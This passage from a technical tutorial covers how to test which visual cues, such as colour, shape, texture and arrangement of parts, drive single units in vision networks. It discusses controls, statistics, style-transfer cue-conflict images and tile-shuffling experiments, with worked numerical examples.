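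An edit can also change two cues at once. Turning a blue bird grey often changes its brightness and its contrast with the background. Recolouring it red, green and yellow at matched brightness would separate the effect of colour from these, because a unit driven by blue should respond weakly to all three. *Integrative characterization of the topography of V4 neural codes using deep learning* (2025), a study of models that predict the responses of neurons in monkeys, pairs images of solid objects under five lighting directions with flat versions at four contrast levels. A response to contrast alone should then appear in the flat images as well. Images that combine one object's texture with another's shape can also change more than one cue at once, as can pictures from automatic image editors.

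A more ordinary problem is that a small sample can hide a real interaction. Suppose the responses to each of the four kinds of image have a standard deviation of 0.3, and we use 36 independent images of each kind. The standard error is then 0.05 for the colour and shape effects and 0.10 for the interaction. A colour effect of 0.80 would be clear, but an interaction of 0.10 would be indistinguishable from zero. Reducing the interaction's standard error to 0.025 would take 576 images of each kind. Making all four versions from the same photographs usually reduces the standard errors, because differences between photographs partly cancel out.

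Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derived guarantees for the scores that researchers use to choose a unit's label. For most of these scores, the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of images. For the AUC, with $n$ images of which a fraction $\rho$ show the category, it is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2\rho(1-\rho)n}}$$

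with probability $1-\delta$. For 10,000 photographs of which 1 percent show bluebirds, the 95 percent margin is 0.14. A set of only 400 photographs gives the same margin if half of them show bluebirds. These are worst-case guarantees, and the actual error is usually smaller, but they show why a few rare images can limit a large dataset.

Yan and colleagues also measured how much a label depends on the particular images used. They used the bootstrap, drawing 100 new datasets by sampling images from the original with replacement, and labelled the unit again on each. They then collected the most frequent labels until these accounted for at least 95 of the 100 runs. On ResNet50 units, labels from Network Dissection were more stable than labels from CLIP-Dissect. We can measure how much a colour effect varies by resampling the photographs in the same way, keeping the four versions of each together.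 But the guarantee that Yan and colleagues give for their set of labels assumes that the right label is among the candidates, and resampling likewise cannot reveal an untested cue.

Testing many units at once produces false positives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity appeared to predict the emotional content of the pictures, because the researchers had tested a very large number of places without correcting for the number of tests. If a layer has 2,048 units and none of them responds to blue, a test at the 5 percent level will flag about 100 of them. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, to about 0.00002.

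*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends running the same analysis on a network with random weights. In its demonstration, an uncorrected analysis of a randomly initialised language model found components that correlated with whether film reviews were positive. In a cue test, this comparison helps show whether an effect comes from training. A filter with random weights can easily respond more to blue than to red, because it adds up the red, green and blue values with unequal weights. Finding this colour effect in a random network would not make the effect in the trained unit any less real, but it would undermine the claim that training had produced a special detector for blue.

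Averages can hide the fact that a unit responds to several unrelated things. If blue non-birds average 0.50, the unit may respond at half strength to all of them, or fully to blue cars and not at all to blue jackets. Plotting the individual responses will usually show which. If the top images fall into separate groups, such as bluebirds and violins, each group needs its own list of cues and its own factorial set, because a design based only on bluebirds can't explain the response to violins.

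### A worked case of good controls

Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, built several of these controls into a study of neurons in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys. They did not run the tests on the animals directly. For each neuron they used a digital twin, a vision network trained to predict the neuron's responses to images. They kept only neurons whose predicted responses correlated above 0.4 with the recorded ones. This left 438 neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and 205 in V4, a later area that responds to more complex features. The procedure for each neuron was as follows:

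1. They ran 1.2 million ImageNet photographs through the digital twin, after setting all of them to the same overall contrast within the neuron's receptive field.
2. They took the 15 photographs with the highest predicted responses. A model that had written detailed captions for them then summarised those captions as a description of what the neuron responds to, such as a dark, glossy, eye-like shape.
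3. The same model turned the description into 15 prompts that kept these features and varied everything else, and an image generator produced a picture for each.
4. They rotated, shifted and slightly rescaled each picture in many ways and kept the version with the highest predicted response.
5. They ranked this response against those to the 1.2 million photographs.

They repeated the process with the 15 lowest responses to describe what suppresses a neuron, but only for neurons with enough activity at rest, since a low response means little in a neuron that is usually silent. A low response also means little in the many network units that return zero for most images.

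The search in step 4 could produce strong responses to almost anything, so Lad and colleagues gave unrelated photographs the same rotations, shifts and rescaling. This table shows the share of neurons that passed each threshold:

| Area and direction | Percentile among photographs | Images from the description | Unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4, activating | above 95th | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, activating | above 99th | 84.4% | 0.0% |
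| V4, suppressing | below 5th | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V4, suppressing | below 1st | 78.9% | 0.0% |
| V1, activating | above 95th | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, activating | above 99th | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| V1, suppressing | below 5th | 56.6% | 23.5% |
| V1, suppressing | below 1st | 47.8% | 4.0% |

At a looser threshold, the 90th percentile, the unrelated images succeeded for 33 percent of V4 neurons and 43 percent of V1 neurons, so a study that used this threshold without a control would have greatly overstated how well the descriptions worked. The descriptions of what suppresses V1 neurons were much less successful than the others, perhaps because a precise angle or spacing of lines is hard to describe and hard for an image generator to draw.

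The comparison may still favour the descriptions somewhat. A neuron counted as a success if its best generated image passed the threshold. If the control had also used the best of 15 random photographs, luck alone should have put about 54 percent of neurons above the 95th percentile ($1 - 0.95^{15}$), even without any rotation. The reported 8.8 percent suggests that the unrelated images had fewer chances to pass. At the 99th percentile, luck with 15 photographs would produce about 14 percent. The search would raise that figure, but it is far below the reported 84.4 percent.

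Lad and colleagues point out that the captioning model, the image generator, the photographs and the V4 twin are all strongly tied to ImageNet, so the descriptions might work less well on other kinds of image. They also had not yet shown the generated images to the monkeys. This second limitation doesn't apply to a unit in an ordinary vision network, because researchers can test the images on the network itself.

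The main limitation for finding cues is that each image matches the whole description. A strong response shows that a dark, glossy, round shape is sufficient, but the neuron might be responding only to the bright highlight. Testing this would require images that are dark but not glossy, glossy but not round, and so on, with the same ranking and control.

### From the unit to the network's decision

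A cue test does not show whether the network relies on the unit when it classifies a photograph as a bluebird. To find out, we switch the unit off and measure how the bluebird score changes. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes this method, called ablation, as a way to test whether a component is necessary for a behaviour.

Switching a unit off means replacing its activation with another value. Mueller considers zero a poor choice unless it is the unit's normal resting value, as it is for SAE features. Alternatives include the unit's average activation and its activation on a different image. Any replacement can also give later layers false information about the image. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) calls this problem information spoofing and says its own method does not entirely eliminate it.

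Showing that blue drives the unit and that the unit drives the bluebird score is not enough to establish that blue drives the score. Mueller illustrates this with a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks, and survives. The boulder made him duck and ducking saved him, but the boulder did not cause his survival. In a network, blue might raise the score through the bluebird unit and lower it by the same amount through another unit.

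A more direct test combines the edited images with a change to the unit. We first record the unit's activation on the grey version of a bluebird photograph. Then we run the original blue version through the network with the unit set to the recorded value. If switching to the grey version lowers the bluebird score by 10 points, and changing only this unit lowers it by 3, roughly 30% of the colour's effect passes through the unit.

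If the score does not change, the unit might still matter, because other units may compensate for its loss. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* mentions cases of this compensation, which is called the hydra effect. Deleting one of two interchangeable cues causes the same problem, and the remedy is similar. We run the network on the grey version, set the unit to the value it had on the blue version, and see whether the bluebird score rises.

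## Setting texture against shape

In the worked test of the bluebird unit, the shape effect covered everything that distinguishes a bird from a toy car, including the bird's outline and feathers. Separating the outline from the feathers is harder than changing a colour, because the feathers fill the outline and partly create it. Researchers usually do it with a cue conflict, an image that has the shape of one category and the surface texture of another, such as a bluebird with elephant skin. They developed these images to study the decisions of whole networks, so both the images and the scores need changes before they can show what drives a single unit.

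### How style transfer makes a conflict image

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, introduced style transfer to redraw a photograph in the style of a painting. The same method can redraw a bluebird in elephant skin. It starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until the image resembles the bluebird photograph in arrangement and a close-up of elephant skin in texture. It measures both kinds of resemblance by comparing activations in VGG-19, an image classifier.

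The content loss compares the new image with the bluebird photograph position by position. If $F_{ij}$ is the activation of filter $i$ at position $j$ for the new image, and $P_{ij}$ is the same activation for the photograph, the loss in one layer is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{content}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j}(F_{ij} - P_{ij})^2$$

A beak in the wrong place raises this loss, so minimising it preserves the arrangement of the bird's parts.

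Texture requires a measure that ignores where things are. Gatys and colleagues used the Gram matrix, which records how strongly each pair of filters responds at the same positions:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}$$

Suppose a layer has two filters and four positions. Filter 1 returns 2, 2, 0, 0 and filter 2 returns 1, 0, 1, 0, so $G_{11} = 8$, $G_{12} = 2$ and $G_{22} = 2$. If we reverse the positions for both filters, all three numbers stay the same, but the content loss between the two versions is 10. The Gram matrix keeps track of which patterns occur together, such as grey and fine wrinkles, but discards their layout.

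The style loss compares the Gram matrix $G^l$ of the new image with the Gram matrix $A^l$ of the elephant skin in several layers $l$. The total loss is a weighted sum of content and style:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{style}} = \sum_l \frac{w_l}{4N_l^2M_l^2}\sum_{i,j}(G^l_{ij} - A^l_{ij})^2 \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{content}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{style}}$$

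Here $N_l$ is the number of filters in the layer, $M_l$ is the number of positions, and $w_l$ is the layer's weight. Gatys and colleagues computed the content loss from one fairly deep layer and the style loss from five layers of increasing depth, each with a weight of 1/5. They set $\alpha/\beta$ to 1/1,000 or 1/10,000. *Controlling Perceptual Factors in Neural Style Transfer* (2016) divides the Gram matrix itself by the number of positions, which depends on image size.

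This definition of texture includes colour, which is its main problem for a cue test. In Gatys and colleagues' pictures, the painting supplied the colours as well as the local structure. A bluebird in elephant skin is therefore grey, and a unit that responds only to blue would appear to respond to texture. We can avoid this by converting both source images to greyscale first, provided the unit still responds to a greyscale bluebird. If it doesn't, we can tint the elephant skin with the bluebird's colours instead.

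Another problem affects units inside VGG-19 itself. The diagonal entry $G_{ii}$ is the sum of filter $i$'s squared activations. If the tested unit is a filter in one of the five style layers, style transfer has already pushed its overall response towards its response to the texture image, so the unit will seem to follow texture whatever cue really drives it. A filter in the content layer will seem to follow shape for a similar reason. Testing these units fairly requires conflict images made with a different network or method.

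### The original conflict images

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made the best-known set of conflict images for *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, which tested whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs) recognise objects by shape or by texture. When they removed texture by turning objects into black silhouettes or line drawings, the networks did much worse than people. But the networks had never seen such images in training, so unfamiliarity could explain their poorer performance. A conflict image contains both cues and looks more like a photograph.

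Geirhos and colleagues started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle. They also collected 48 texture images, three per category. For animals these were mostly patches of skin or fur. Bottles have no such surface, so a "bottle texture" was a photograph of many bottles side by side. They kept only source images that all four of their networks classified correctly.

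For each of the 256 combinations of a shape category and a texture category, they generated five images. This gave 1,280 images, 80 for each shape category. In 80 of the 1,280, both cues came from the same category, so there was no conflict, and the researchers left these out of the score:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

Here $n_s$ is the number of images for which the answer matched the shape and $n_t$ the number for which it matched the texture. People had a shape bias of 95.9 percent, compared with 42.9 percent for AlexNet, 31.2 for GoogLeNet, 22.1 for ResNet-50 and 17.2 for VGG-16. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which every photograph has the texture of a random painting, its shape bias rose to 81 percent. The formula excludes answers that match neither cue, which were common because both people and networks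 found a substantial fraction of the images hard to recognise.

### The test for a single unit

Shape bias depends on how class outputs compare on the same image. Suppose a network's cat output is 8 for an ordinary cat, 6 for a cat covered in elephant skin, and 0 for images with no trace of a cat. If the elephant output for the stylised cat is 7, the network classifies the image as an elephant, which counts as a texture decision. Yet the cat output is still three quarters of its value for an ordinary cat, even though only the cat's shape remains. A network's shape bias therefore does not show which cue drives a particular output, and it cannot be measured for a hidden unit, because a hidden unit does not classify images.

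For a unit test, we instead compare the same unit's activation across images. With elephants as the foreign category, the images form the four-way design of the previous section. These invented results are fractions of the unit's average response to unedited bluebird photographs:

| | Bluebird texture | Elephant texture |
|---|---|---|
| Bluebird shape | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Elephant shape | 0.50 | 0.05 |

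Style transfer produces all four images. The top-left image, for example, is a bluebird redrawn with another bluebird's plumage. The two images without a conflict serve as sham edits, and the 80 images that Geirhos and colleagues left out of their score also have no conflict. Here the sham edits show that style transfer alone lowers the response to a bluebird from 1.00 to 0.80. We should also record the response to the unedited elephant, which might be 0.05.

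Write $a_{ST}$ for the response with both of the unit's own cues, $a_S$ with only its own shape, $a_T$ with only its own texture, and $a_0$ with neither. The share of the response that each cue restores is then

$$r_S = \frac{a_S - a_0}{a_{ST} - a_0} = \frac{0.15}{0.75} = 0.20 \qquad\qquad r_T = \frac{a_T - a_0}{a_{ST} - a_0} = \frac{0.45}{0.75} = 0.60$$

The difference, $r_T - r_S = 0.40$, can serve as an index that is positive when the unit responds more strongly to texture and negative when it responds more strongly to shape. The remaining 0.20 of the response appears only when both cues are present. If we had divided by the range between the unedited photographs, 0.95, the shares would have been 0.16 for shape and 0.47 for texture, and style-transfer artefacts would have made both cues look weaker than they are.

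The index should appear with the two shares, because it is near zero both for a unit that needs both cues and for one that accepts either.

The foreign cue can also lower the response directly. If the unit has negative weights for grey wrinkles, a bluebird in elephant skin will activate it weakly even if the outline matters a great deal. Repeating the test with other foreign categories and with a plain grey surface would reveal this. If $r_S$ rises from 0.20 to 0.50 on the plain surface, the elephant skin was suppressing the response.

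### Estimating how much of a layer follows each cue

A conflict test examines one unit and one category at a time, whereas Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, estimated how much of a whole layer encodes each cue. They took single-object photographs from PASCAL VOC, a standard dataset of everyday scenes, and used a fast form of style transfer to redraw each one in the same five textures. This produced pairs of images with the same shape but different textures, made from one photograph, and pairs with the same texture but different shapes, made from photographs of different categories.

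For each unit $i$, they measured the correlation between its activations on the two images of a pair, $z_i^a$ and $z_i^b$, over many pairs:

$$\rho_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z_i^a, z_i^b)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z_i^a)\,\mathrm{Var}(z_i^b)}}$$

A unit that responds to shape has similar activations for the two images of a shape pair, so the correlation $\rho_i$ between its activations is high for shape pairs and low for texture pairs. If the activations follow a normal distribution, their mutual information, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, is at least $-\frac{1}{2}\log(1-\rho_i^2)$.

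Islam and colleagues then added up the correlations over all units to get a score for each cue. From these scores and a baseline, a softmax function (which turns scores into shares that add up to 1) divided the layer's units among shape, texture and a remainder. These are the estimates for the final stage, which has 2,048 units:

| Network | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 349 | 692 |
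| ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet | 536 | 477 |
| ResNet-50 trained on both, then ImageNet alone | 376 | 640 |
| BagNet-33 | 284 | 825 |
| BagNet-17 | 278 | 839 |
| BagNet-9 | 276 | 841 |

BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 whose receptive fields are at most 33, 17 or 9 pixels wide, too small to cover the outline of a large object. The order of the networks is what we would expect, but the numbers are not counts of individual units. A softmax gives every cue a share above zero, so even BagNet-9 gets 276 "shape" units, only 73 fewer than the ordinary ResNet-50. Local edges probably contribute too, because the two images in a shape pair come from the same photograph and share the lines inside the object and in the background as well as the object's silhouette.

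The estimates also varied with depth. In the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, the shape share rose from 12.5 percent in the first stage to 17.0 percent in the last, while the texture share fell from 42.2 to 33.8 percent. Training on Stylized-ImageNet changed the balance mainly in the last two stages. Units that follow shape are therefore more likely to be found late in the network.

For a single unit, we can skip the softmax and compare the two correlations directly. They measure whether the unit's activation varies with shape or texture across images in general, which is a broader question than the one the conflict test covers. A bluebird unit returns almost zero for most photographs of buses and sofas, so a few images would determine its correlations. The pairs should include plenty of bluebirds and similar birds.

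### Indices from the study of visual cortex

Neuroscientists also compare shape and texture, using indices that work for any unit. In *Integrative Characterization of the Topography of V4 Neural Codes*, Bian, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied a digital twin of the monkey visual area V4. Each of its outputs predicts the activity of a patch of cortex 90 micrometres wide. They tested the two cues with separate sets of images rather than setting them against each other. One set contained simple closed shapes built from convex and concave curves, and the other contained 112 photographs of textures at four rotations. They scaled every image to the receptive field and centred it there.

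Their sensitivity index compares how much the response varies within each set, using standard deviations. Their texture preference index (TPI) compares the average responses. With $\sigma$ for a standard deviation, $m$ for an average, and the subscripts $s$ and $t$ for shapes and textures, the two indices are

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\sigma_s - \sigma_t}{\sigma_s + \sigma_t} \qquad\qquad \text{TPI} = \frac{m_t - m_s}{m_t + m_s}$$

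Sensitivity and the TPI can disagree. Suppose a unit returns 3 for every shape, 4 for half of the textures and 0 for the other half. The standard deviations are 0 for shapes and 2 for textures, so the sensitivity is −1, which means that only differences in texture change the response. Bian and colleagues averaged only responses above zero, which here would give an average of 4 for textures and a TPI of 0.14, a slight preference for texture. If we include the zeros, the average for textures is 2 and the TPI is −0.20, a preference for shape. Including or excluding zeros could easily change the result for a network unit, since many units return zero for most images.

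### Units that mix both cues

A layer as a whole may separate shape from texture even when a unit in it responds about equally to both. Suppose unit 1 returns $s + t$ and unit 2 returns $s - t$, where $s$ is the strength of a shape cue and $t$ the strength of a texture cue. Each output mixes the cues, but adding the two outputs gives $2s$, and subtracting the second from the first gives $2t$.

In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) searched for combinations like these in vision networks. They multiplied a layer's activations by a matrix $Q$ and divided the result into a content part, a style part and a remainder. They trained $Q$ so that the same scene in two artistic styles had similar content parts, and two scenes in the same style had similar style parts. $Q$ could be a permutation (which only sorts the neurons into groups), a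 rotation of the activation space, or any invertible matrix within a limit that kept it numerically stable.

In their test set, each image shared its content with 99 others and its style with another 99. For each image, the researchers found the 99 nearest neighbours in each part. The style ratio is the fraction of neighbours with a matching style in the style part, divided by that fraction in the content part. The content ratio is the equivalent for content. A ratio of 1 means no separation. For Swin-Base, a vision transformer, the ratios were:

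| Type of matrix | Style ratio | Content ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| Rotation | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Any invertible matrix | 16.1 | 5.3 |

Several other families of networks showed a similar pattern. ResNets were the main exception, since none of the three methods found style well in them. On the conflict images of Geirhos and colleagues, the content part followed shape and the style part followed texture.

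We can also apply the conflict test to a direction in the content or style part, just as we can to an SAE feature, because a direction is a fixed combination of neurons and gives one number per image. If a neuron labelled "bluebird" responds to both outline and plumage, a nearby direction may respond to only one of them.

The low ratios for permutations do not rule out specialised neurons, because a few could go unnoticed in a large group. The evidence from vision networks also concerns only which images are neighbours. Saha and colleagues did not remove the content part from a vision network and check whether recognition suffered, although they ran similar tests on small recurrent networks trained on cognitive tasks.

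### Which objections apply to units

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, argue that the original conflict images do not show their cues clearly enough. They had 88 people name the shape or texture in these images and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture. The objection applies just as much to units, because if people can't recognise plumage on a stylised elephant, a weak response to the image is poor evidence that the unit ignores plumage. Researchers running a manipulation check should therefore ask people about the shape and the texture separately.

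Kim and colleagues also found that the cues are not fully separated. Across many networks, accuracy on the shape cue in conflict images correlated with accuracy on line drawings but not on silhouettes, which suggests that style transfer preserves local edges better than the overall outline. A unit that needs the whole silhouette could therefore score low on $r_S$ because the silhouette is hard to make out. Accuracy on the texture cue was related to accuracy on shape images, so the textures probably contained some shape.

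Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that style transfer puts the texture on the background as well as on the object. This can inflate the response to texture in any unit whose activation is an average over positions. Suppose a unit returns 1 wherever there is plumage and 0 elsewhere, and the bird fills a quarter of a bluebird photograph. The average is 0.25 for the photograph but 1.00 for an elephant image covered in plumage texture, so the texture seems to produce four times the response that a real bluebird does. Taking the maximum over positions instead gives 1 for both images.

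One remedy is to fill the foreign object's silhouette with the texture and leave the background white. Geirhos and colleagues did this in a control experiment, and the networks' texture bias was weaker than with style transfer. They considered the results much harder to interpret, because the images did not separate texture from shape as clearly. A filled silhouette also loses the lines inside the object, such as the edge of a folded wing.

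Kim and colleagues also object that style transfer does not control how informative each cue is. For example, a keyboard in elephant skin can look like only elephant skin. For a unit, we can vary $\alpha/\beta$ and measure $r_S$ and $r_T$ at each setting. If texture has the stronger effect only at settings where people can no longer make out the shape, the result reflects how the cues were mixed more than it reflects the unit.

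Their objection to ratio scores also applies to single units. A network that recognises the shape in 8 percent of images and the texture in 2 percent has the same shape bias as one that recognises them in 80 and 20 percent. A unit with $r_S = 0.08$ and $r_T = 0.02$ would get the same ratio as one with 0.80 and 0.20, although neither cue drives the first unit much.

Other objections do not apply to units. Burgert and colleagues suspect that people favoured shape partly because they answered by clicking icons that showed outlines. Kim and colleagues object to scoring networks on a short list of categories, because a network whose first choice is "rabbit" can get credit for "cat" if rabbits aren't on the list. Measuring a unit's response involves neither icons nor a list of categories. If the unit is a class output, we should use its raw score rather than the final probability, which depends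 on all the other outputs.

As an alternative, Kim and colleagues created REFINED-BIAS, a set of 6,000 images that isolate one cue each. The shape images come from ten categories that people can recognise by shape, such as clock and hourglass, and the texture images come from ten others, such as strawberry and brain coral. People agreed much more about these images, with kappas of 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. The score for each cue is the mean reciprocal rank:

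$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

$N$ is the number of images and $r_i$ is the rank of the correct category among the network's outputs. An image scores 1 if the category comes first, 1/2 if it comes second and 1/100 if it comes hundredth. A ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49 on this test, which is no real preference, and 0.77 on the conflict images.

REFINED-BIAS cannot replace the conflict test for a bluebird unit, because it represents each category by only one of the two cues. A clock output, for example, could be tested on clock shapes but not on clock textures. REFINED-BIAS also relies on ranking categories, which a hidden unit doesn't do. But its separate cues and its ranking are both easy to adapt, by making separate images of the bluebird's shape and plumage and ranking the unit's response to each among its responses to ordinary photographs.

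### Degrading a cue instead of opposing it

A different approach is to weaken one cue in an ordinary photograph and measure how much of the response remains. Burgert and colleagues did this with 800 photographs from 16 categories. To suppress texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges. To suppress shape, they cut the image into a grid of squares and shuffled them, three by three for overall shape and six by six for local shape. They suppressed colour by converting to greyscale. This table shows the accuracy that remained, as a share of accuracy on the original photographs:

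| | Overall shape | Local shape | Texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |

Burgert and colleagues concluded that these networks rely mainly on local shape, not texture. But their manipulation checks show that the edits differed greatly in strength. The bilateral filter left about 52 percent of the texture, by measures of fine detail, while the six-by-six shuffle left about 18 percent of the shape, by measures of edges. The larger drop in performance under shuffling could mean that shape matters more, or only that the shuffle removed more shape than the filter removed texture.

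Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this by comparing edits that do equal damage to the differences between categories. They described each image with a fixed set of hand-designed measurements and found the combinations that best separate the 16 categories in clean photographs. Separability $J$ is the scatter between categories divided by the scatter within them, and the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI) is the proportion of it that an edit removes:

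$$\mathrm{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{edited}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

If an edit reduces $J$ from 4 to 3, its SDI is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues suppressed texture with Gaussian blur and shape with grid distortion, which warps the image smoothly. At similar SDI values, all five of their convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blur than from distortion, which suggests that they rely more on texture.

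It isn't clear how much of this reversal comes from the matching, since Jiang and colleagues also changed both edits. In a pilot comparison with one setting for each edit, before matching by SDI, four of the five networks lost more from blur. Their ResNet-50 kept 72 percent of its accuracy under grid distortion, while the basic ResNet-50 of Burgert and colleagues kept 28 percent under the six-by-six shuffle. Yet both edits reduced one measure of edge structure to about a fifth. The two studies trained and scored their networks differently, but part of the gap is probably due to the artificial borders that shuffling adds and the way it mixes the object with the background. Gaussian blur also weakens edges, so it isn't a pure texture edit.

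For a unit, the equivalent measurement is its activation on the edited photograph divided by its activation on the original. Suppose the bluebird unit keeps 0.50 of its response under blur and 0.70 under grid distortion. To see whether the two edits are comparable, we can calculate the SDI for bluebirds against similar birds and check how other units in the layer respond. If the typical unit keeps 0.50 under blur and 0.95 under distortion, the bluebird unit's response to blur is ordinary, but it is unusually sensitive to distortion.

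### Preference and reliance

Jiang and colleagues call the result of a conflict test a preference, meaning which cue dominates when the cues disagree. Reliance is how much each cue contributes on ordinary images. Preference and reliance can differ even for a very simple unit, because a cue contributes only when it appears in the photograph.

Suppose a unit's activation is $0.6t + 0.4s$, where $t$ and $s$ run from 0 to 1 and measure how visible the bluebird's plumage and outline are. In a conflict test, the plumage alone produces 0.6 and the outline alone 0.4, so the test shows a stronger response to texture. Now suppose that 80 percent of the bluebird photographs show a distant bird, with $t = 0.1$ and $s = 1$, and the rest are close-ups with both at 1. Removing the outline lowers the activation by 0.4 in every photograph. Removing the plumage lowers it by 0.06 for a distant bird and 0.6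 for a close-up, or about 0.17 on average across the set. The activation on these photographs therefore depends more than twice as much on shape as on texture, despite the result of the conflict test.

The conflict result is correct in this case, but it shows only that, when both cues are clearly visible and disagree, the unit responds more to a bluebird's plumage on an elephant than to a bluebird's outline filled with elephant skin. To measure how much plumage contributes to the unit's response to ordinary bluebirds, we would have to degrade the plumage in a representative sample of bluebird photographs, including distant ones.

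## Scrambling the arrangement of parts

A bluebird covered in elephant skin still has its beak at the front of its head and its tail at the back. If the bluebird unit responds to this image, its response may depend on that arrangement, or it may respond to a beak, a wing and a tail wherever they appear. Researchers test this by keeping the parts and changing where they are. They shuffle square tiles of the image, move whole parts of the object, or synthesise a new image with the same local patterns in a different layout.

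### Shuffling square tiles

For tile shuffling, we cut a bluebird photograph into a grid of equal squares, put the squares back in random order and record the unit's activation. We repeat this with finer grids. Each grid needs several random orders because some orders barely change the image. A two-by-two grid has 24 possible orders, and only 9 of them move every tile.

This table gives invented results for three units that respond strongly to bluebirds. The photographs are 224 pixels wide, and each response is a fraction of that unit's response to the intact photographs.

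| Grid | Tile width | Feather unit | Head unit | Whole-bird unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 224 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 × 2 | 112 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 4 × 4 | 56 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| 8 × 8 | 28 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 16 × 16 | 14 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A unit's response falls once the tiles are too small to contain the feature it responds to. The feather unit keeps most of its response until the tiles are 14 pixels wide, while the whole-bird unit loses more than half at the first cut. The effect of shuffling depends on the tile width relative to the size of the bird. A 56-pixel tile holds half the length of a 112-pixel bird, but it could hold all of a 40-pixel bird, and shuffling would then leave that bird's parts in their original arrangement.

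We also need to know the unit's receptive field and how its activation is pooled. Suppose the activation is an average over positions. If the receptive field at one position lies inside a single tile, the response there simply moves with the tile, and the average stays the same. Shuffling can therefore change the average only through receptive fields that cross a border. For tiles $s$ pixels wide and a receptive field $r$ pixels wide, the share of positions that avoid the borders is

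$$\left(\frac{s - r + 1}{s}\right)^2$$

if $r$ is no larger than $s$, and zero otherwise. This counts the edge of the image as a border and assumes one position per pixel. It gives these shares:

| Receptive field | 2 × 2 | 4 × 4 | 8 × 8 | 16 × 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 pixels | 83% | 67% | 41% | 8% |
| 23 pixels | 65% | 37% | 5% | 0% |
| 47 pixels | 35% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| 95 pixels | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

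A flat curve means little for a unit with an 11-pixel receptive field, because the unit could not detect the arrangement of a large bird anyway. For a unit whose receptive field covers the whole image, a flat curve is good evidence that the arrangement doesn't matter. A falling curve is harder to interpret. With a 47-pixel receptive field, the borders of the four-by-four grid affect 97 percent of positions, so the response may fall because of the borders rather than because the bird's head is in the wrong place.

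If the activation is a maximum over positions, one intact head can keep it high even when the rest of the bird is scrambled. If we record a single position without pooling, moving the head out of the receptive field will lower the activation even if the unit doesn't depend on how the parts are arranged. In a vision transformer, every patch can influence every other from the first layer on, so the receptive field is the whole image. Aligning tile borders with the network's patch borders at least keeps the content of each patch intact.

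### Borders and other side effects

Shuffling the tiles adds straight, high-contrast edges that no bluebird has. We can soften these edges by blurring the tile borders, as long as we apply the same blur to the sham edit, a version whose tiles stay in place.

Scrambling can also raise a response. *Differences in selectivity to natural images in early visual areas (V1–V3)* reports that scrambled images produced more activity than intact ones in the first three areas of the visual cortex. To check for this in a network unit, we shuffle photographs of other categories in the same way. With $a$ for the response to bluebirds and $b$ for the response to other categories, the share of the bluebird response that survives is

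$$R = \frac{a_{\text{shuffled}} - b_{\text{shuffled}}}{a_{\text{intact}} - b_{\text{intact}}}$$

Suppose scrambling lowers the response to bluebirds from 1.00 to 0.60 and raises the response to other photographs from 0.05 to 0.25. Then $R$ is 0.35 divided by 0.95, or 0.37. The gap between the two responses has shrunk by 63%, although the response to bluebirds fell by only 40%.

Shuffling small tiles changes an object's surface texture as well as the arrangement of its parts. Echavarria, Nasr and Tootell (2016), in *Smooth versus Textured Surfaces*, divided pictures of 32 objects into 32-by-32 grids and shuffled the squares. They described the intact and shuffled pictures with 2,457 measurements of local image structure, then ranked 300 other objects by which group they resembled more. Those most like the intact pictures had smooth surfaces, and those most like the shuffled pictures had textured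 ones. Two regions of the human visual cortex, one selective for objects and one for faces, responded more to the smooth objects than to the textured ones, although none of these objects were scrambled. Both regions also responded less to faces with freckles than to the same faces without freckles. A unit with a similar preference for smooth surfaces would respond less to a shuffled bluebird even if the position of the parts made no difference.

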